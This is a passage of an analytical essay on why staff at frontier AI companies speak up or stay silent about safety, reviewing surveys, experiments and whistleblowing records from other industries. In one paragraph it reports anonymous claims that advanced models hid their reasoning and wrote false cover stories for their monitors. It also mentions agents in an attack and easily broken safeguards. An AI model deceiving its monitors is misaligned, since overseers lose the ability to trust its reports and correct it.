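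That week, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He called the company's culture "broken" and argued for safety measures as strict as those in nuclear power, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

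In November, more than two dozen unnamed sources spoke to Mills about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. The October dismissals hadn't stopped everyone at OpenAI from talking, but they may have discouraged people from being quoted by name.

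### Opinions and facts

People who speak under their own names mostly give opinions. The specific facts tend to come from people who don't.

| Who spoke | By name? | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July petition | At least the prominent ones | That governments should help to pace AI development |
| Coxon and Robinson, on leaving | Yes | That their employers or the industry were not careful enough |
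| Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch, while employed | Yes | Their own views on the risk |
| Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, April 2025 | No | That the company had cut safety tests from months to days, and ran them on earlier versions of its models |
| A Meta employee, August 2025 | No | The contents of a 200-page internal policy on chatbots |
| Mills's sources, November 2026 | No | How unreleased models behaved in internal tests |

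There are exceptions. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote in 2024 that the company had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures. Some staff also criticise particular decisions once they are public. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who had objected to the "Right to Warn" letter, publicly criticised the company for sending subpoenas to non-profit groups that had opposed it.

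But confidentiality agreements forbid employees to publish test results, while few companies now try to stop them from saying they are worried. Staff can therefore talk openly about extinction even if the engineer with the faulty hacking test couldn't tell anyone outside the company about it. Both sides' accounts of the October dismissals fit this pattern. OpenAI tolerated Korbak's public unhappiness, and the dispute is about what he and the others told outsiders in private.

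Regulators need specific facts. They can check whether a test ran with some of its tools switched off, but they can't do much with a researcher's estimate that AI is 10% likely to kill everyone. General warnings still have some use. After Coxon resigned, senators from both parties called for investigations, and an investigator with legal powers can ask for the test results.

### The 22 collected cases

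The 22 cases that AIWI has documented show a similar split. Six involve named people, but only Kokotajlo's is mainly about a company that now develops only frontier models. AIWI groups his case with those of the other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter. In the other five, Frances Haugen took internal documents out of Facebook, Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, Shane Jones warned about Microsoft's image generator, Jack Poulson left Google over a censored search engine for China, and Gebru had a dispute with Google. The remaining 16 cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, reached the public through anonymous sources.

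Three of the named people founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. The anonymous reports also had effects. After Reuters published Meta's chatbot policy, which had allowed "sensual" conversations with children, Meta revised it and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

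AIWI defines a safety case broadly. Its anonymous cases include delays in building data centres and the departure of half of xAI's founders, and in some the sources were government officials, not company staff. Its list has seven cases about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic, although its summary counts only six for OpenAI and five for xAI. None is about Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind might be safer, its staff might be more loyal or more afraid, or reporters might have fewer contacts there.

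AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and chose those that concerned AI safety or frontier companies. It worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but did not contact the companies. It found that most insiders first raise concerns internally and take them outside the company when that fails, and that every named case had some effect on the company.

The way the cases were found could produce both results by itself. Suppose 100 employees warn their managers about a danger. The managers fix 60 of the problems and ignore 40, and ten of the employees they ignored go to the press. A researcher who collects press reports finds ten cases, and the internal channel failed in all of them, although the true failure rate is 40%. Reporters and researchers are also less likely to notice a disclosure that changed nothing, so a collection of known cases will make speaking up look more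 effective than it is.

The record of dismissals is also incomplete. The public hears about a dismissal mainly when the person is well known and willing to talk about it. Someone who accepted severance pay and promised to stay silent won't be on any list, and neither will someone whose manager stopped inviting her to meetings. Knowing about the missing cases could make employers look better. If OpenAI regularly dismisses people with no views on safety for using unapproved apps, its treatment of Korbak and Balesni looks more ordinary, but nobody outside the company can count those dismissals.

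### Leaving or staying

On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Mishkin was more open to staying. When she announced the coalition, she wrote that some people might be asking whether to leave, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective, but the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its best critics. Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't help much when the harm is public. A researcher who quits an AI company, for example, is still exposed to its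 models like everyone else.

OpenAI's experience in 2024 partly supports his worry about losing critics. By May, eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One of them, Jan Leike, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team the same week. But the company later hired Korbak and Balesni, who were at least as outspoken.

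Korbak's work is also a good argument for staying. The public learned from METR's report how many agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, and METR needed someone still working at OpenAI to answer its questions. But a safety researcher who stays also helps the company build its next model and makes it look more responsible than it may be. The employer can also end the arrangement at any time, as happened to Korbak.

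People who leave don't gain as much freedom to speak as they might expect. They still can't publish confidential facts, and in 2026 many of their colleagues were already voicing their opinions without resigning. Coxon mostly gained attention. He repeated what Anthropic's staff had been writing to each other. Four days later, Amodei published a long essay calling for slower progress, which the heads of several rivals endorsed. If dozens of researchers resigned in the same way, each would probably get less attention than he did.

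Staff have more power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Many were ready to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Those employees wanted to keep their chief executive and, in many cases, to protect the value of their shares, so it may be much harder to organise the same threat over safety. Hundreds of people at OpenAI signed the July 2026 petition, but it was addressed to the US government, and the signatories don't seem to have threatened their employers.

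## Surveys and experiments on why employees keep quiet

Most staff at AI companies don't resign in public, sign petitions or talk to reporters. To find out why they keep quiet, researchers can survey them, or put volunteers in a comparable position and watch what they do. The surveys of AI staff are few and weak. Psychologists and economists have studied silence more carefully, but in students, oil and gas workers and other people outside AI development.

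### What AI staff told AIWI

For *AI Companies*, AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. Many did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap that would make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

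Fear may also partly explain why staff know so little about these channels. One insider found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures, and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on them. At a company like that, taking the training can suggest to managers that an employee has a concern to report.

AIWI also ran an anonymous survey. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and none was confident that a government would understand a report and act on it. About 55% didn't know about the whistleblowing policy their company said it had, and over 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. These answers suggest that uncertainty and a sense of futility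 keep employees quiet at least as much as fear does.

The percentages are hard to weigh without the number of respondents. AIWI first sent survey links through its own network and later invited the public to take part. Every respondent supported publishing the companies' whistleblowing policies, which AIWI campaigns for, so the respondents are probably not typical.

A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey. On the same web page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Cautious researchers, the people AIWI most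 needs to hear from, may well close the page if they notice the contradiction.

Filmed interviews have the opposite problem. Palisade found people for its video project through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something to say, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Only one of the published interviews was with someone from Anthropic, and that person had already left.

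### The Movchan Agency poll

A poll by Movchan Agency, a communications agency, produced a much more dramatic figure. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of the AI workers polled had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% named fear of losing equity.

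How much this matters depends on who answered and how the agency found them. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or staff at any firm that sells a chatbot. Unless the agency can show that its respondents work at frontier AI companies, readers can't draw conclusions about those companies from the figure.

The question's wording also makes the result hard to interpret. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who let a colleague exaggerate a model's test score counts as silent. It specified professional risk as the reason for keeping quiet, so the answers can't show how fear compares with futility. It also asked whether people had ever kept quiet, so a fairly outspoken workforce could produce nearly the same result. Suppose that everyone has had ten concerns so far and decides independently each time, with an 85% chance of speaking up. The chance that a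 given person has kept quiet at least once is then 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%.

People in other industries give similar answers. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees from various industries, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2022), a researcher on workplace courage reports that employees confront their superiors about illegal, unethical or hurtful behaviour only about a third of the time. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) found that a third of the more than 1,000 Americans surveyed would not report misconduct because they feared the consequences. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in publicising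 this result.

A communications agency also benefits from a striking statistic. Many respondents said they would leave for an employer with a more honest public position, and such agencies sell help with public positions. The poll is at most weak evidence that people who work on AI worry about blacklisting and equity, and insiders had already given more detailed accounts of both.

Even a well-run poll would not show what people withheld, because an employee who kept quiet about a rounding error would give the same answer as one who kept quiet about a dangerous capability. The pollster could ask for details, but a respondent who gave them might breach her confidentiality agreement and identify herself.

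Attitudes may also have changed by the time of the poll. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees of AI companies in September. Six of them said some staff were now urging top executives to pause development. A question about whether someone has ever kept quiet can't detect such a change, because a person who once kept quiet but now speaks up would still answer yes.

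### Fear, with and without retaliation

Experiments can show whether people hold back even when nobody could punish them. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave students a telephone message for another participant, who was to call home about either good or bad news. The students were more likely to pass on the whole message when the news was good. They hadn't caused the bad news, and the other participant had no power over them, so fear of retaliation can't explain the difference.

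They may have wanted to avoid an awkward scene. In an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson (1987), students told someone the result of a test that person had just taken. The students took about twice as long to begin when the result was a failure as when it was a success, but only if the test-taker could see them. This is an argument for giving the engineer with the faulty hacking test a written form she can fill in at her desk, even if it isn't anonymous.

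Some evidence supports the insiders who expect subtle penalties. NC State University's *Why do leaders like bootlickers* (2025) describes two studies in which researchers randomly assigned participants to situations where an employee either challenged or supported the leader. Leaders gave less authority to employees who challenged them, because they saw those employees as a threat to their leadership. An employee given less authority for this reason would find it hard to prove retaliation, and the manager might sincerely deny it.

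Kyle Brykman and Addison Maerz studied people who already thought speaking up was risky when they joined a team. In Smith School of Business' *How Leaders Can Help Teams Find Their Voice*, Brykman explains that someone who sees a manager shut down a colleague concludes that it isn't safe to speak. Morrison and Milliken had described this chilling effect in theory.

Blacklisting is harder to study, but Ernesto Reuben and Matt Stephenson (2013) tested something similar in a laboratory game. Members of small groups could lie for money, and other members could report them. Enough members reported lies to make lying unprofitable. But when groups could choose their own members, even those in which nobody lied generally shunned people who had reported a lie. If employers behave similarly, a whistleblower could have trouble finding work even at companies with nothing to hide, and a law that binds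 only her old employer would not prevent this.

### Rewards, protection and public approval

Economists also use games to study whistleblowing itself. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo put participants in a simulated firm. The manager could break the law to enrich the firm at the expense of other participants, who represented the public, and employees could report it. The researchers varied whether a whistleblower received money and whether the public could express approval or disapproval.

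Rewards made people more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. The prospect of public judgment encouraged reporting when the public understood how much the fraud harmed them, but discouraged it when they understood less. An insider may therefore expect more blame than thanks for revealing a technical problem, such as someone switching off a model's tools during a test, if most people can't see why it matters.

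Klaus Abbink and Kevin Wu (2017) studied bribery, where both sides gain and neither has a reason to complain. They found that rewarding people who report their own bribes can deter bribery. They also compared pairs who dealt with each other once and pairs who did so repeatedly, since it is harder to betray a partner one expects to meet again. Their results apply only loosely to the engineer, because she has not taken part in a crime.

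Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider (2020) ran an experiment in which employees could gain protection from dismissal by reporting their employer. When employees only had to claim they believed there was wrongdoing, they made more reports, both true and false, and the false ones made the prosecutor in the game less willing to investigate. A stricter standard, which required the facts to support the claim, reduced the problem. But someone with an early, uncertain warning about AI often can't meet that standard.

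Participants in these games risk a little money for an hour or so, not a career, equity, a work visa or friends on the team. The experiments can therefore show which way a reward or a protection pushes people, but not how large it would have to be to change behavior at OpenAI. The results on rewards do agree with the historical cases that Beri and Baker collected, in which the stakes were real.

### Futility

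Many employees keep quiet because they see no point in speaking. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* (2010), by James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison, uses data from 439 full-time employees. More than a quarter had held back comments on routine problems to avoid wasting their time, and about a fifth had done so out of fear. Gender, education and income made no difference to how much people withheld. Because these were routine problems, the balance between futility and fear may be different for a serious danger.

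People who think speaking up is pointless may be right. MacMillan et al. (2020) point out that leaders have limited attention and have to neglect some of what reaches them. They may therefore neglect a warning even when someone took a risk to give it.

AIWI's respondents seemed most pessimistic about governments. Koch's example in The Cognitive Revolution is a researcher who studies the inner workings of models and has to explain to a state attorney general a finding she doesn't fully understand. Respondents strongly supported a single dedicated channel for reports. Some doubted that a lawyer would understand the problem, so even free legal advice might go unused.

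### Uncertainty about the danger

Participants in the whistleblowing games learn from the instructions what the offence is and whom it harms. AI staff rarely have such clear information. There may be no law against what they have seen, no agreed limit that it exceeds, and no earlier case to compare it with.

A 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley shows how much such doubt matters when other people are present. They let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two people working for the experimenters sat in the room and ignored it, only one student in ten did. Those who didn't report it had generally decided that it was steam, or something else that didn't matter, so they weren't suppressing a warning.

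Park, Tangirala and colleagues (2024) found something similar in workplaces. Their paper, *Unnoticed problems and overlooked opportunities*, examined "ambiguous threats", which are complex, unprecedented and hard to predict. In field surveys and experiments, employees facing such threats were more likely to miss problems in their organisation's processes or products, and so less likely to speak up. The researchers registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Employees often stay silent on ambiguous threats*, the experiments had 1,193 participants, and the research included another 436 people who worked in oil and gas.

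Park and Tangirala (2025), in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, attribute the silence to mental overload and reliance on leaders. People react to an obvious warning such as a gas alarm, but an odd pattern in the data takes effort to interpret, so a busy employee turns to a task she can finish.

Some of this silence comes from employees who did notice a problem. Georgia Tech's *Hyunsun Park’s Research Discovers That a Preoccupation With Failure Empowers Employee Voice* quotes an employee who saw that some readings were off, wasn't sure whether it was serious, and kept quiet to avoid raising a false alarm. This employee needed to know that being wrong would be acceptable, while someone who never notices a problem needs training or more time to look. A law against retaliation wouldn't help either of them much, although the quoted employee might have been a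 little afraid of looking foolish.

Experience doesn't seem to remove AI staff's doubts about how severe a risk is. A senior member of one company's safety staff told AIWI that the difficulty of judging severity made it extremely hard to speak up. Junior staff often rated this difficulty lower, though Koch warned that the pattern might be due to a small sample.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch for the podcast, had been in this position. In late 2022 he was one of the outsiders who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. OpenAI gave the testers a version it expected to refuse harmful requests, and they found its safeguards trivially easy to break. Labenz didn't think the model was powerful enough to do irreversible damage, but he worried that OpenAI's control over its models was falling behind their abilities. He couldn't tell how serious this was. He considered going to the press,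 but thought publicity might draw more investment into AI and make things worse.

Labenz asked friends who worked on AI safety for advice, and one suggested contacting OpenAI's board. After he spoke to a board member, the company removed him from the programme, saying he had talked to outsiders. By his account, it also hinted that METR, which he had started to work with, might lose some of its access. He was therefore punished for seeking advice that helped him decide whether he had anything to report. Labenz thinks those conversations benefited OpenAI, because he might otherwise have gone to the press. AIWI now offers insiders a safer way to get such advice by putting their questions anonymously to independent experts, without asking for confidential information.

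A company could remove some of the ambiguity by deciding in advance what staff must report. For example, it could require a note to the launch committee whenever a safety test ran differently from the plan, so the engineer wouldn't have to judge whether the missing tools mattered. Such a rule would produce many harmless reports. If staff noticed 1,000 irregularities a year and ten were dangerous, checking them all at an hour each would take one person about half a year. A frontier AI company can easily afford that, but the reviewer has to stay attentive through the 990 that don't matter. An alert also doesn't guarantee that staff will stop a test. OpenAI's staff let one continue after an alert in June 2026.

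### Deference to managers

Employees also follow unwritten rules about speaking up. James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified five common beliefs of this kind in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), which began with interviews with nearly 200 people at a large technology company. Employees assume that the boss feels attached to whatever they want to criticise, and they expect speaking up to damage their careers. They also think they need solid data or a solution before they speak, and that they mustn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others. In surveys of other employees, these beliefs helped to explain silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for influences identified in earlier research.

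The rule about solid data is sensible for proposing a new product. In AI safety, it can require the engineer to prove that the model is dangerous before she mentions the faulty test, even though that proof might come from the rerun she wants to ask for.

Good managers don't necessarily solve this. Park and colleagues found that ambiguity had a stronger effect on employees who considered their managers capable and caring, because they assumed the managers would deal with any threat. The finding concerns how much ambiguity changes employees' behaviour, not how often they speak up overall, so those who trust their managers may still report clear dangers more readily than those who distrust them.

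AI companies with a reputation for safety may be especially prone to this, since their staff have some reason to believe that a competent person is already looking into the problem. Many of the people Koch spoke to believed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would fix any obvious flaw internally. They may be right about obvious flaws, but a faulty test that produces a plausible score is harder to notice.

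A flatter hierarchy might not help much either. The Center for Creative Leadership warns that people who share leadership still defer to each other, based on informal status instead of rank. At an AI company, that status might belong to the researcher whose method everyone uses. The person chairing a meeting to decide on a launch could ask everyone to write down their doubts before that researcher speaks.

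## Records of whistleblowing in other industries

AIWI could document only 22 cases involving AI. Other industries have produced thousands of whistleblowers, enough for quantitative research on who speaks up, what harm they suffer for it and whether money makes a difference.

### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation in Washington. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent up to about three hours per case on interviews and news reports. Where the sources were unclear on a point, they gave a range, counting the unclear cases first as "no" and then as "yes".

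The typical whistleblower was about 45, well educated and in a mid-level or senior job at a large organisation. Half first reported the problem internally and half went straight to an outsider, but at least 83% eventually reported it externally. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Speaking out harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped the careers of 17–30%.

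At least 87% of the whistleblowers had some moral motive, but at least a third also had a grudge. A manager may therefore be right that a complainant is bitter but wrong to ignore the complaint.

Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. The low percentage probably reflects which cases make the lists more than how whistleblowers behave, because a case is more likely to become famous if the public knows who spoke.

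The main weakness of the sample is that it contains only cases that surfaced and in which the report had some effect. Beri and Baker took notes on colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little about them to publish. The 87% figure therefore doesn't establish that conscience makes people speak, since the silent colleagues may have had just as much of it. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, 18 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 75%.

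### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started from the frauds instead of the whistleblowers. They collected shareholder lawsuits against large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and removed the weak ones, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first brought the alleged fraud to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower, because the scandal was already coming out when her information did.

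Dyck and colleagues identified 152 cases in which someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of them, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators for 13% each. Auditors, whose job is to check the accounts, exposed about 10%, and the SEC 7%. The researchers think employees expose more fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it.

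This list is incomplete too. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come out in normal times. The estimate is based on older frauds that came to light when the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed and its former clients faced extra scrutiny. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, though Anthropic's review of its old test runs was a similar exercise at one company.

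### What speaking out costs

The largest set of records on what happened to individual whistleblowers comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. Anyone who knows of such a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) draws on a list of 5,138 of these suits, filed between 1994 and 2012, and traces up to 1,168 of the people who filed them.

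| Study | People counted | Share suffering retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed a large fraud | 82% |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued under the False Claims Act | About 79% |

These rates are probably too high for reporting in general, since reports that a company welcomes rarely reach the courts or the press. The last two figures also rely on the whistleblowers' own allegations. Some of the named employees in the fraud study had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had fired them for speaking or they had spoken because they were fired.

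The financial damage looks smaller than those figures suggest. Dey and colleagues compared each whistleblower with someone of the same gender and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. Over the next ten years, the whistleblowers' income was 7–9% lower, a loss of about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years.

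Dey and colleagues estimated each whistleblower's income from the median income of their neighbourhood, so someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. Rewards were also very uneven, which the average hides. Fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement, so most people probably faced the consequences of whistleblowing and got no money. Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, 52% found a new job at least as good as their old one, and 35% changed industry.

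### Company hotlines

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs the hotlines and presumably benefits from evidence that they work. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment. Workplace safety made up 8.1% and accounting only 0.7%, although Congress had required the hotlines in 2002 because of accounting concerns.

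Companies whose staff made more use of internal whistleblowing hotlines had fewer lawsuits and fines afterwards. In an earlier version of the study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a company one standard deviation above the average in hotline use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. If heavy hotline use were mainly a sign of a badly run company, one would expect more lawsuits and larger settlements.

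This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both advertise their hotlines and get sued less. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, which fits that explanation. Still, given this result, directors of a frontier AI company should probably be worried if it receives far fewer reports per employee than other companies do.

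### Whether rewards bring people forward

Dyck and colleagues' evidence that rewards encourage whistleblowing comes from health care. The US government pays for a lot of medical treatment, so employees there can more often sue under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of health-care frauds, against 14% in other industries. The difference persisted when the researchers controlled for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. The sample is small, though. Judging by the percentages, employees exposed only about nine of 22 health-care frauds.

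In the same study, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more frauds after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made it easier for them to report fraud confidentially and gave them some legal protection. The researchers had only about two years of data from after the law, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Dey and colleagues had a better test of rewards. In 1994, 2002 and 2007, federal appeals courts in three regions made decisions that increased what a whistleblower could expect to win. The 2007 decision, for instance, allowed penalties much larger than the damage done. Each decision applied only to the courts in its region, so the researchers could compare those courts with the rest of the country before and after. Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits where the rewards had gone up. The Justice Department also investigated the average suit for 36.5%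 longer, which suggests it took the new ones seriously.

This is fairly convincing evidence that money affects whistleblowing, because neither the employees nor their companies chose where rewards would rise. The effect is modest, however, and comes from increasing existing rewards. Introducing rewards in an industry that has none could have a larger or smaller effect.

Dyck and colleagues recommended in 2010 that the government extend rewards to corporate fraud in general, and Congress largely did so that year. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In fiscal year 2025, it received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). In fiscal year 2024, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress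 for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024).

So very few people who send a tip get any money, and even those who qualify for an award may not. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower qualified after explaining complicated transactions to the investigators and identifying key witnesses, but there was nothing to pay out because the SEC had not yet collected anything from the offender.

### Objections to rewards

Companies complain that rewards attract false reports. Dyck and colleagues found fewer frivolous suits in health care, where rewards are most available, than in other industries. That test is indirect, because shareholders, not whistleblowers, filed those suits. Dey and colleagues studied suits filed by whistleblowers and found that the share ending in a settlement went up by about 3% when rewards rose. If the extra suits had been mostly baseless, that share should have fallen. But more than 70% of suits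 in the sample never settled, so weak claims were common to begin with.

The SEC received 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, or 540 to 900 tips per employee each year. They argue that false reports are dangerous mainly when they lead to penalties, because a company that expects a fine whatever it does has no reason to obey the law. Regulators therefore need enough competent staff to tell good reports from bad. This would be easier for an AI regulator in one respect, because frontier AI companies employ few people compared with the number who might write to the SEC.

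Businesses also worry that employees will sue for a reward without telling the company first. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would limit the reward to 10% for anyone who sues without first using the internal channel, and cap all rewards at $15 million. The institute belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members are the companies that get sued. The worry is still reasonable, because a company can often fix a problem faster than a court can.

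Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing. This is weak evidence that the share held steady, because a small change would be hard to detect.

If half of all whistleblowers used to report internally first, and the number of whistleblowers then rose by 6.9%, with all the additional ones going straight to court, the share reporting internally first would drop only to about 47%.

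Stubben and Welch's data, however, hint that the SEC rewards Congress introduced in 2010 led some people to take accounting complaints to the SEC instead of internal hotlines. Accounting complaints became a smaller share of hotline reports after the rewards began. But that share could also have fallen because other complaints grew, and complaints about personnel matters peaked as a share in 2017, during the #MeToo movement. The SEC tries to avoid drawing reports away from internal channels by sometimes paying more to people who reported internally, while leaving that step optional. It didn't say in its 2025 report how many of the 48 award recipients had reported internally.

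Another objection is that paying people to do the right thing may weaken their wish to do it. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found conflicting evidence on this, and in the laboratory game described earlier, rewards did little to weaken other motives. For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed people who had sued under the False Claims Act and stood to gain a lot from it. According to Beri and Baker, the motives these people named most were integrity, justice and altruism, though they had good reason to say so whatever their motives were. In Beri and Baker's own sample, money played a part in 27% of cases and may have been the only motive in one, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

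On the whole, the objections seem to be arguments about how to design a reward rather than good reasons not to offer one. The objection about internal channels has the least evidence for or against it.

### What people disclosed when states narrowed secrecy agreements

Between January 2019 and January 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses staff reviews of employers on the website Glassdoor to study what people then disclosed. It compares reviews from before and after the laws, in these three states and in others, and in industries that use non-disclosure agreements heavily and those that use them less. The paper counts non-disparagement agreements as non-disclosure agreements.

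Average ratings fell by about 5%, and reviewers wrote 8% more about their employers' faults. They also became 20% less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid. Complaints to the federal agencies for discrimination and workplace safety seem to have increased too. In the version published in 2026, ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

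So contracts keep some people quiet, although Beth Barnes may be right that hers had little effect on her. The study can't fully isolate the role of the contracts, because the laws also banned retaliation, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effect to news coverage at the time.

Journalists seem to have benefited as well. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that after states weakened these agreements, the press published more about the companies affected, and in a more negative tone. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and, like frontier AI companies, a lot of media attention.

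By contrast, Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues (2026) found in a survey of US federal employees that non-disclosure agreements did not significantly reduce people's intention to report harassment formally, while fear of retaliation reduced it a lot. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a formal complaint to one's own employer rarely breaks a secrecy agreement, but a public review might.

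The laws may also have had a drawback. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* that start-ups hired fewer women after states weakened the agreements, apparently because they saw greater legal risk, although they also promoted more women. An AI company that can no longer silence its critics might similarly avoid hiring people it expects to speak out.

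The three laws cover only unlawful conduct, so none of them would help the engineer with the faulty hacking test. California's law had been in force for more than five years when OpenAI's exit agreement leaked, and it hadn't stopped the company from asking people to sign the agreement.

### How much of this applies to AI companies

The findings about people probably carry over best to AI companies. Employees there also come across problems in their ordinary work and tend to try internal channels before going outside. There is no obvious reason why their managers would retaliate less.

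The findings about rewards are harder to apply to AI. A reward is a share of a penalty, which a company pays only if it has broken a law, and much of what worries AI staff breaks no law. An investigator can also check a claim of fraud by comparing the company's accounts with what happened, whereas a warning about a model is often a prediction. The engineer's case falls in between. An investigator could use logs to prove that the test ran with some tools switched off, but not that the model is dangerous. If the law required companies to report their tests accurately, the false entry in the launch file would be a violation much like fraud, and a reward could work in the usual way even without proof that the model is dangerous.

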